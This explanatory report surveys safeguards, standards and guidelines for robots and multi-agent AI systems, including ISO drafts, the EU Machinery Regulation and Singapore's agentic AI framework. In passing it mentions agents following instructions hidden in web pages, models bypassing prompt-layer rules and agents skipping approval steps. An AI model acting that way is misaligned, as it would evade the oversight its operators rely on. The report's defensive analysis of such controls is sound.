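# Safeguards and guidelines for robots and multi-agent AI systems, and their effect on public trust

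## Robots, multi-agent systems and the safeguards around them

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to move machines through places where people live and work, and to run groups of software programs that pass tasks to one another. Both can act in ways that nobody wanted. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that makes such behaviour rarer or less harmful, such as a speed limit on a robot, a person who has to approve a payment, or a button that cuts the power. Governments, standards bodies and companies publish guidelines on which safeguards to adopt. Whether the safeguards work is a separate question from whether people trust a system more because its operator follows a guideline, since people's fear of a machine may not match the danger it poses.

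### Embodied AI and multi-agent systems

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a driverless car. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where classical robots and AI agents overlap. It can choose its own steps, unlike a welding arm that repeats a programmed path, and it can physically injure people, unlike a software assistant that books flights. Perlo and colleagues concede that the term is partly a marketing technique to set recent innovations apart from traditional robotics. Researchers also apply the term to simulated bodies, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, although only a physical machine can injure anyone.

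A programmer can restart a simulation from a saved state, but a robot that spills a chemical can't undo the spill. *Physical AI* therefore argues that planning has to consider whether the system could recover from an action as well as whether the action is likely to succeed. A model's fluent description of a physical task is weak evidence that it can do the task. It may explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate the glass's mass or detect that the glass has begun to slip.

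An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the usual design, in which a language model sits inside software that runs a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. The software turns the model's output into actions, so a developer can add an approval step there.

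A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents, in software or in robots, whose actions affect one another. The agents may message each other directly, or one may change a calendar or file that another reads, so an organisation can end up with a multi-agent system without intending to build one. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. The main exception was programming, where some commercial tools split a job among several worker agents.

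### Gemini Robotics 2

Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that the AI company Google DeepMind released in July 2026, combines robotics with AI agents. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes two kinds of model that work together. An embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, interprets the scene, plans the robot's task and directs a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

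In outline, a task begins when a person asks for something in ordinary language. ER 2 processes the video feed, divides the request into steps and passes the first step to the movement model, which produces the motor commands. ER 2 keeps processing the video, estimates whether the step has succeeded, and either has the robot try again or moves on to the next step. A task can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

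The two models can be used separately. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that a developer attaches the movement model as a tool, like navigation software or a web search. ER 2 can therefore direct different kinds of robots, and in one demonstration it had Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, fetch a snack. Several robots can also share a task. Google DeepMind has shown a humanoid and a two-armed robot working together, each doing the part that suits its body.

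All this depends on ER 2 accurately tracking a task's progress, which it does unevenly. Hansen and Xu report that in the company's evaluations, ER 2 put video frames into the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time. It was much better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, about the time a robot at walking pace takes to cover a metre.

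### One warehouse, three arrangements

Designers can connect agents in many ways. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guideline from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes three simple ones, called sequential, supervisor and swarm. In a hypothetical warehouse, people pack parcels while wheeled robots bring them shelves of goods. Software agents read the orders, check the stock, assign jobs to the robots and plan their routes.

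In a sequential arrangement, the agents work in a set order, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input. The order agent sends a list to the stock agent, which adds shelf locations and sends the result to the assignment agent, and so on until a robot moves. People can follow this sequence easily, but a mistake can also pass from one agent to the next. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that causes later steps to reorder far too much or too little. In the warehouse, the same figure might also send a robot through a busy packing area to fetch an empty shelf.

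In a supervisor arrangement, one agent is responsible for the whole job and calls specialised agents as needed. It gets a location from the stock agent and a path from the route agent, and it can change the plan when a robot breaks down. ER 2 directs a movement model in much the same way. The supervisor is a convenient place to put checks, but an error in its plan can affect every robot on the floor.

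In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand jobs to one another. Each warehouse robot might carry its own agent, and one with a low battery would pass its job to a neighbour. The work continues if one agent fails, but because no agent has all the information, an investigator may struggle to reconstruct why a robot was in a particular aisle. Reid and colleagues treat this scattering of information as a risk factor in multi-agent systems generally. Real systems often mix the arrangements. For example, a supervisor might assign the day's work and leave the robots to trade jobs among themselves.

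### Where unintended behaviour comes from

Unintended behaviour is harmful or unwanted action that no developer, operator or user meant the system to take. For example, sabotage aside, a warehouse robot might hit a packer because it misread an instruction or misjudged the scene, because of a mechanical or software fault, or because of an interaction between parts that each work as designed.

Robots can carry out their orders perfectly and still cause harm if the agent directing them misreads an instruction. For example, a shift manager might type "clear aisle 4" to have staff pick up loose boxes, and the assignment agent might send six robots to remove the shelves while people are still working there. Missing information can do the same damage as ambiguous wording. Reid and colleagues describe an office assistant that passes on a contractor's travel request without a departure city. The booking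 agent fills the gap with an assumption that is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

A robot can receive a clear instruction but misjudge the scene, for example by classifying a crouching packer as a carton. It can also identify the objects correctly and still miss what will happen next. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, even though it may have recognized both the glass and the table. Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what objects, people and instructions mean in context. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and correct their own work, warns that a task can count as a success and still leave a hazard behind. For example, a robot may deliver a shelf to the right bay but block the fire exit with it.

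A mechanical or software fault is the most familiar of the four. A brake wears out, a wheel jams, or a position reading arrives too late for the robot to steer by. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective controls working when needed, and engineers had methods for calculating it long before language models existed.

The last source is harder to find because nothing has broken. Suppose the route agent sends robots down the aisle with the least traffic, while a staffing agent sends packers to the aisle with the fewest robots. Both check the same map at the same moment and choose aisle 7. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed a defect. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Perlo and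 colleagues describe a simpler physical case in which a swarm of machines gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. The problem can also arise inside one robot, if its planning software plans for a shorter braking distance than its motor controller can deliver.

Accidents often have more than one of these sources. For example, a worn brake may do no harm for months, until the robot's software misjudges a scene and the robot has to stop short. It is still useful to distinguish the sources because fixing one may leave the others unchanged, as when a robot gets new brakes but still receives ambiguous instructions such as "clear aisle 4".

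### Five families of safeguards

Safeguards fall roughly into five families: limits on what the system can do, checks on proposed actions, human approval, monitoring, and stopping.

- Limits settle in advance how far the system can reach, for instance by capping the robots' speed, barring them from walkways and letting the stock agent read records without changing them.
- Checks test an action before it happens, as in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), where a separate calculation of the positions that each of two robots could reach filters the commands a language model proposes.
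- Human approval holds an action back until a person agrees to it, which suits rare and irreversible steps better than the thousands of small movements a robot makes in an hour.
- Monitoring records and examines what the system does, so that people or software can notice trouble early and trace its cause later.
- Stopping brings the system to a safe state, preferably through an emergency stop that works even if the AI does not.

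How well a safeguard works depends heavily on where it is applied. The warehouse could write "never enter the packing area" into the model's instructions, but this prompt-layer control would work only if the model followed it. Or it could program the motor controller to reject any destination inside that area. This would be a structural control, a limit that the surrounding software or hardware enforces regardless of what the model outputs. IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval structurally where they can, since a model may bypass or lose track of a rule in its instructions. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends the same for the boundaries of what a robot may do. However, structural controls enforce exactly what somebody specified. If the packing area moved last week and nobody updated the map, the controller would keep the robot out of the old location instead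 of the new one.

Human approval and stopping are less dependable safeguards than they seem. People who review a long stream of requests tend to approve what an automated system proposes without checking it properly, which is known as automation bias. Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous, for example when it halts with a heavy load raised above a packer. Injuries also cannot be reversed by software, as wrong database entries often can.

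The usual approach is to combine safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together help prevent accidents. This works only if the layers don't share the same weaknesses. For example, if the planner, the action check and the monitor all rely on one camera, dirt on its lens can make all three fail.

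Google DeepMind's own documents are a reason not to rely on the reasoning model alone. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Yet the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind wrote that the similar feature in version 1.5 was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A warehouse that used ER 2 around its packers would still need a protective stop independent of the model, and would be using ER 2 in the sort of setting its developer rules out.

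### Guidelines, standards, law and trust

A guideline is a published text that tells organisations which safeguards to adopt, whether or not it is binding. A standard is a guideline agreed by a standards body, with requirements that a product can be checked against. For example, "Keep robots at a safe distance from people" is advice, whereas a standard would have to specify the distance, the speed at which it applies, and how to measure it. Unlike guidelines and standards, laws are enforced by a state, and organisations cannot opt out of them. Perlo and colleagues favour industry-led standards partly for their speed, because they can offer some clarity before legislation and international agreements are in place.

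An organisation can follow a guideline without showing that its system is safe or convincing people that it is. Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves reliance, while trust is how far people rely on it or are willing to. Suppose a warehouse's robots brake well in bright aisles but badly in the dim loading bay. A packer who steps in front of them without looking, because they have always stopped, trusts them too much in the loading bay. A colleague who always walks the long way round them trusts them too little in the aisles. Both need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. More trust is not always better, because a certificate that made the packers bolder without any change to the brakes could lead to more injuries.

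Different kinds of evidence show different things about safeguards and public trust. The text of a guideline shows what its writers want organisations to do, and an audit can show whether they do it. Engineering calculations can establish that a robot will stop in time, if the assumed speed, floor surface and sensor delay are correct. Controlled tests show how a system behaves under conditions the testers chose, but *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cautions that a run of trials without an accident does not prove that the risk is zero. Records and investigations of deployed systems cover ordinary use, but include only the problems that someone noticed and reported. Surveys measure what people say they trust. To learn what changes how much people rely on a system, researchers need experiments that vary one thing, such as an explanation or a safety label, and observe what people do.

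## Guidelines for robots: what they require and how they are written

The most detailed guidelines for robots are the safety standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Each standard covers a particular kind of machine and sets out how its manufacturer must address the ways it could hurt people. ISO's standards are voluntary, but the European Union and China are introducing binding rules for robots. Some AI developers also publish their own safety frameworks.

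### How ISO writes a standard

An ISO standard starts as a proposal. If the national bodies accept it, a working group of experts prepares a working draft, and the technical committee for the field reviews the next version, the committee draft. The national bodies then comment and vote on a Draft International Standard. A final draft goes to them for formal approval before publication.

Outsiders can help shape robot standards through their national standards body. In 2025 the British body, BSI, put a proposal for a standard on self-balancing robots online for comment until 12 April, according to a notice from the MTA, a British manufacturing association. BSI's robotics committee would then consider the comments when deciding the UK's response.

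The late stages of writing a standard can take years. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots such as delivery machines and home helpers, dates from 2014. National bodies voted on a new version, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. The new version was still unpublished when Robot Magazine, a French trade journal, prepared a guide to the rules for humanoids, according to an AI-written summary of the guide, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026). Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition of the standard, but ISO had not published one.

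### From a hazard to a test

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 deals with hazards one at a time, including battery faults, collisions, and instability while a robot carries a load. For most of them, the manufacturer first tries to remove the hazard through the robot's design, then adds safeguards against the remaining danger, and then tells users what they still need to watch for. Finally, it has to verify that these measures work.

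If a safeguard depends on the robot's control system, the manufacturer also has to determine how reliable that system must be. To do this, the manufacturer estimates how severe an injury could be, how likely the dangerous situation is, and whether a person could avoid it. These estimates set a required level of performance, and the greater the risk, the less often the control system is allowed to fail.

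A robot carrying linen along a hospital corridor, for example, could hit a patient who steps out of a doorway. A frail patient might be seriously injured and be too slow to move away, and people step out of doorways all day, so all three estimates suggest that the control should be very reliable. The manufacturer could make the robot lighter, fit a sensor that triggers a stop, and state in the manual the steepest slope the robot can brake on. An engineer would then measure the braking distance with a full load. An annex to the draft contains an example of how to evaluate it.

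This method works best when engineers can list the hazards in advance and test for each, which is hard to do for a robot that plans its own actions. The draft has a clause on autonomous decisions, with the same steps from design to verification, but it runs only from page 34 to page 35, while the chapter on wearable robots takes up about ten pages. A short clause can still be demanding, but nobody can test every action a robot might choose in response to a spoken request. Perlo and colleagues note that demonstrations of robot safety increasingly rely on statistical evidence from repeated trials instead of exhaustive tests.

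### A standard for robots that can fall over

The self-balancing robots in the 2025 proposal include humanoids, four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. All need continuous control to stay upright and may become unstable if they lose power. An emergency stop that cuts the power is the safe choice for most machines, but it could make a humanoid fall on the person in danger.

A humanoid robot could do real harm if it fell. Prather and Keller (2025) collected data on more than 160 humanoid models for *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE. The robots averaged 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, and nearly all had shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. A robot like that could trap a small child or an older person underneath it.

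No ISO standard covered this danger in factories and warehouses. According to the proposal, ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing machines. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industrial settings. None of the three therefore covers the danger from a two-legged robot carrying boxes through a warehouse. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap.

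Working Group 12 of ISO's robotics committee is drafting a safety standard for humanoid robots. Novanta, a technology company that belongs to the group, describes the process in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). Manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts debate the wording in detail at meetings that last several days, and smaller groups write and revise passages between meetings. Novanta says companies benefit from taking part in several ways, including learning early where regulation is heading and having a chance to shape the standard. The companies that will have to meet the requirements are therefore helping to write them. They know the machines well, but they also have a reason to avoid requirements that their own products would fail.

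ISO began developing *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would put publication in mid-2028. The text had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. No publication date had appeared by September.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop, a hospital lobby or a home. It excludes robots that people ride or wear, and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a remote worker steers throughout, although such a robot could fall on someone just as hard. The draft also omits hazards from extreme climates, explosive surroundings and dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A separate Part 2 will cover how a company integrates the robots into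 a particular workplace.

The drafters also have to decide how specific the requirements should be. Novanta reports that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, because a detailed rule about today's control software could soon be out of date. This approach makes sense only if there is an agreed way to measure the outcome. For example, "the robot must fall safely" could mean that it lowers itself to the ground, that it falls away from people, or that it gives a warning first. Prather and Keller call stability the "critical bottleneck" for humanoids because it is where performance measures and safety tests are most urgently needed.

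### One robot, several standards

According to Le Fil Robotique, the standard that applies to a robot in Europe depends more on how a company uses it than on how it looks. A humanoid that fits parts on an assembly line in the morning and greets visitors at reception in the afternoon could fall under two different standards. A buyer therefore has to define where the robot will work and who will interact with it before checking the manufacturer's claims.

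The main reference for factory work is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes Part 1 as covering the robot itself and Part 2 as covering its application and the robot cell, the area in which it works. A robot arm that is harmless when moving foam blocks can be dangerous when swinging a blade, so a safe arm does not guarantee a safe installation. Traditional industrial robots work behind guards, while collaborative robots can work near people but must limit the force of any contact. Neither arrangement suits a humanoid that helps an older person out of bed, a task Prather and Keller describe as beyond the current standard for collaborative robots.

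Prather and Keller conclude that standards for humanoids have gaps in three areas: classification, stability and interaction with people. A shared classification would show which existing standards apply to a given humanoid and what new ones it needs. Interaction includes psychological effects, since a lifelike body can lead people to expect more intelligence and emotional understanding than the robot has. To keep standards bodies from issuing conflicting requirements, they suggest that ASTM should lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. Members of their group work on robots and standards, so they are well placed to identify missing tests. The group's claim that common standards would win public trust is a prediction that needs evidence from the public.

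Some standards address how machines work together. ISO published ISO 21423:2026 for factories and warehouses that use mobile robots from several makers, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade report. The standard sets common communication requirements so that operators need fewer custom-built links between brands, but good communication is only part of safe coordination. The announcement mentioned no certification scheme and no timetable for manufacturers to adopt it.

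### China's plan for 100 standards

China is writing humanoid standards on a much larger scale. In August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, which more than 200 companies would promote and implement. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the plan's subjects include terminology, interfaces, capability grades, unique identifiers for each robot, safety governance and assessments of social impact. The public could comment from 25 August to 23 September.

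The ministry has reasons to write standards quickly. It counts more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half of the world's total, and a government programme aims for the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 units. But a target of 100 standards measures only how many are written, and companies could adopt dozens of standards on vocabulary and connectors without making their robots safer.

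On 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed a stronger measure, a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the planned requirements. A humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, get a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. It would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence. Each robot would carry a code that nobody can alter, and its owner or recycler would have to destroy its data irreversibly when scrapping it. The ministry also proposed eight other mandatory standards, including standards for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids.

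These are still proposals to write standards, with a comment period from 3 to 9 December. Some of the requirements would be easy to check, such as whether a robot has an off switch for its emotional mode. The planned limit on "excessive" emotional companionship would be much harder to enforce, because somebody would first have to define how much is excessive and how to measure it.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

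The European Union's binding Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most machinery, including robots, with exceptions such as road vehicles, aircraft and machines for military use.

Before selling a robot in the EU, its manufacturer must assess the risks, design the robot to meet the Regulation's health and safety requirements, and compile technical documentation. The manufacturer must then carry out a conformity assessment or have another body do so, sign a declaration, and attach the CE mark. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years and hand over source code if an authority gives reasons for needing it to check compliance.

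The required risk assessment resembles the method in ISO's standards. The manufacturer defines the robot's intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and decides whether to reduce the risk. The manufacturer must try to eliminate a hazard before relying on protective devices, and may rely on warnings only for the risk that remains, so telling people in the manual not to stand near the robot is no substitute for making the robot able to detect them.

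Some requirements apply specifically to machines that learn or work together. If a manufacturer designs a machine to change its behaviour after sale, the assessment must include the hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from those changes. It must also cover interactions between machines that function as a whole, which could include a coordinated fleet of warehouse robots. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy must tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

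If current technology prevents a manufacturer from fully meeting a requirement, the Regulation says it must come as close as possible. This matters for walking robots, because nobody can yet guarantee that one will never fall. Authorities and manufacturers may disagree about whether a robot comes close enough.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that outside assessment is compulsory for only six categories of machinery, although Perlo and colleagues give the impression that third parties test machines under the Regulation generally. The six categories include vehicle lifts and safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Humanoids are not a category of their own, but a robot would be covered if a self-changing system decided when it should stop for a person. Using a language model only to plan the robot's tasks would not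 be enough.

The rules for AI in machines are still incomplete. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now go into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add them through secondary legislation called delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU has standards for such AI under the Machinery Regulation, high-risk systems that follow standards under the AI Act are legally presumed to meet the machinery requirements.

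Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to this arrangement. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They fear that a narrower legal definition of "safety component" could take such braking systems out of the high-risk category.

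The amending regulation gives some support to both sides. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which should cover an emergency brake. But the provider determines the intended purpose, and a system intended only for convenience or user assistance does not count. If a feature slows a vehicle near people, the manufacturer might therefore market it as driver assistance, even if workers come to rely on it for their safety.

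### A developer's own framework

Google DeepMind's framework of semantic, physical and operational safety layers is a different kind of guideline because the company wrote it for its own models. In one example, its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model analyses a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. The semantic layer can cover dangers that machine-safety standards leave out, because those standards deal mainly with harm the machine itself could cause. The company's researchers have also written robot constitutions, lists of natural-language rules for a model that controls a robot.

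Google DeepMind describes these layers but does not set a pass mark for them or name an outside body to check them. It has not tested its models on every make of robot, and it tells users they are responsible for using the models and any equipment safely. Outsiders with access to a model can test how it behaves, but they have no published requirement to compare the results with.

Suppose customers discover that a robot does not stop for people who are crouching. If the manufacturer claims to follow an ISO standard that requires the robot to stop, a test laboratory can show that the claim is false. ISO has no power to fine the manufacturer or recall the robot, although a customer may be able to sue under its contract. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that the robot does not comply must immediately fix, withdraw or recall it. If the robot puts people at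 risk, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities in every member state where it made the robot available. Under a framework like Google DeepMind's, the developer may improve the model or warn its users, but the framework sets no penalty for a developer that does neither.

Broad ethical guidelines are even harder to check. In *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, Moon, Cunha and colleagues set out values such as dignity, privacy, safety and predictability. The roadmap grew out of a 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany and has more than 30 authors, from fields including robotics and philosophy. They stress that people, not robots, are responsible at every stage, from design through independent verification, software updates and daily use to the robot's disposal. One of the urgent gaps they identify is a lack of indicators for progress. Without these, nobody could show that a company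 that endorsed the roadmap's values had failed to meet them.

The roadmap's attention to software updates is useful because an update can change a robot that has already passed its checks. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that requires certain new protective measures. A planned update would not meet that definition, so its safety depends largely on how well the manufacturer anticipated its effects in the original risk assessment.

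### Do the rules come too late?

Perlo and colleagues argue that policy has fallen behind the technology. They see no suitable process for certifying robots that may move freely through homes, shops and schools. In their view, existing consumer-safety laboratories, which check components such as materials and locks, cannot realistically evaluate the AI as well. Perlo and colleagues would make certification compulsory before public use, with stricter tests for a driverless limousine than for a toy. They also propose "black boxes" that record what a robot sensed, and if possible how it reasoned, in the minutes before an accident, though they acknowledge that such recordings would raise privacy problems.

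Academic research shows a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt mainly with physical safety and less with standards, cybersecurity and social questions. It also found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

Liu makes a broader version of the argument. He defines governance lag as the delay and the mismatch in capability between a measurable change in how embodied AI is used and an institutional response that can deal with the consequences. Authorities may be slow to see where companies use robots, to act on what they see, or to support the people who lose out. Liu focuses mostly on jobs and economic power. For example, robots could take over half of each warehouse worker's tasks without changing the warehouse's employment figures, so ordinary labour statistics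 would miss the change. He suggests, as illustrative thresholds, a review when the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year and workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%.

One argument against writing detailed rules now is that the robots are arriving slowly. Liu concedes that systems built on general AI models are still largely in research, pilot projects or early commercial use. His figures for rapid growth, such as China's 295,045 new industrial robots in 2024, are mainly for conventional machines. Deploying robots also takes money, maintenance and changes to the workplace, which gives regulators time they do not have with software. If they write detailed rules before anyone knows how people will use humanoids, they could require tests for the wrong dangers. Liu answers that a technology becomes harder to control once companies and workplaces depend on it.

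Europe's timetable supports a narrower complaint, that the law will apply before the standard for showing compliance is due. Liu counts a response as substantive if, for example, it changes an enforceable obligation, while preliminary consultations alone do not end the lag. By that test, the Machinery Regulation is a substantive response, while ISO's committee draft and China's proposals are not yet. But the Regulation will apply about 18 months before ISO 25785-1 is due. During that time, manufacturers of walking factory robots will have a legal duty to make them safe but no dedicated ISO standard that explains how to show this. Manufacturers and inspectors will have to decide for themselves which tests are good enough.

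### The case for voluntary standards

Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, has urged American policymakers to favour voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique, reporting her recommendations, notes that Agility has a commercial interest in them. Her argument therefore needs close examination, but it could still be right, because engineers who build humanoids know how these robots fail, and a standard is easier to revise than a law.

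The speed advantage of standards over legislation is smaller than it sounds. ISO expects to take three years to develop ISO 25785-1, and its revision of ISO 13482 was still unpublished almost two years after the vote on the draft closed. The EU took about three and a half years from adopting the Machinery Regulation to applying it, which is also slow but not obviously slower. Even Perlo and colleagues, who favour industry-led standards alongside legislation, worry that large international bodies may not keep up, and look to companies to develop and adjust standards faster. A small group of companies can certainly agree faster, partly because it has fewer critics to satisfy.

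A voluntary standard also gives the least protection to people near the robots of companies that ignore it. Supporters can answer that customers will avoid unsafe products. Perlo and colleagues accept that a good safety record could become a selling point, but warn that competition may equally push companies to release products too early. The people at risk are also often not the customers, as when a warehouse worker has no choice in which robots the company buys. Ståhl and Romani object on legal grounds that standards "cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee".

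The European system tries to use both law and standards. The law sets the duty, and standards can supply a recognised way to meet it. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 already has an annex that relates its clauses to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers must make their robots safe but keep some freedom in how they do it. For walking robots with AI safety functions, neither the dedicated standard nor the new legal requirements are likely to be complete before mid-2028.

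## Guidelines for AI agents: what they ask and how they are written

Guidelines for AI agents are newer than robot standards and contain less that a laboratory could measure. A 2025 survey by Reid and colleagues found emerging principles for governing groups of language-model agents but no established standards. Singapore published IMDA's framework in January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI)'s announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

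The framework has four parts. Organisations should assess and limit the risks before they start, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. IMDA wrote it mainly with office software in mind. But it counts controlling devices among the things an agent's tools can do, so it would also cover the agent that assigns jobs to warehouse robots.

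### Deciding what an agent may do

IMDA judges risk by how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on how much error is acceptable in the task, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily someone could undo its actions. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong time, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has read.

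The likelihood of failure depends on how freely the agent chooses its own steps, how complex the task is, how many agents interact, and how much of the system an outside supplier runs. Access to outside systems affects both the likelihood of failure and its severity. An agent that uses the web may leak data to strangers or follow instructions hidden in a web page.

Unlike the risk estimate in ISO 13482, IMDA's factors have no weights and do not determine a required level of performance, so two companies could both follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

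Once an organisation has chosen a task, it should give the agent only the tools and data the task needs, a principle known as least privilege. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the organisation should track all its agents in a central register. People should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so that, for example, a packer who may not change the stock records cannot have an agent change them. IMDA accepts that some risk will remain despite these measures, and leaves the organisation to decide whether it is tolerable.

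### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

Dayos, a company that sells agents for automating office work, replaced its own IT ticketing system with one of its agents. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

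| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket after the user confirms the proposed fix |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
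| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The agent closes Tier 1 tickets without an engineer looking at them first, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos considers this safe because every action in the tier is reversible. That is plausible for password resets but less so for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an engineer can withdraw it two weeks later, but the person may already have read the contents. Dayos keeps permission changes in Tier 3, so the risk in Tier 1 depends heavily on how it distinguishes them from access requests.

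The case study reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It shows how a company can turn IMDA's factors into a working rule, but offers little evidence that the rule is safe, because it does not give the agent's error rate or the scores that separate one tier from the next.

### Keeping human approval meaningful

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, since few reviewers will read pages of raw logs. For a complicated job, letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan may be more useful than offering only a yes or a no.

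Human approval is a weak safeguard if reviewers give it out of habit. In version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2026, IMDA told organisations to audit their human oversight regularly but did not explain how. Version 1.5, from May, suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, how quickly they respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

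These measures are useful but ambiguous. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers trust the agent too readily (automation bias), or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. IMDA does not specify what rate should concern an organisation. Adding a few test requests that a careful reviewer ought to refuse could help tell the two explanations apart.

CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, is designed to limit how often it asks for approval. It can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them. Approval to edit expires at the end of the session, while approval to run a particular command can be permanent. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. Programmers therefore don't have to approve the same harmless command repeatedly, but their safety depends partly on the software recognising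 suspicious commands.

### Testing, rollout and monitoring

An agent can produce the right result in the wrong way, for example by skipping an approval. IMDA therefore wants organisations to test the whole workflow, including which tools the agent uses and in what order. An agent can behave differently each time it receives the same request, so testers should repeat each test and vary the conditions slightly. They should also test agents separately and together.

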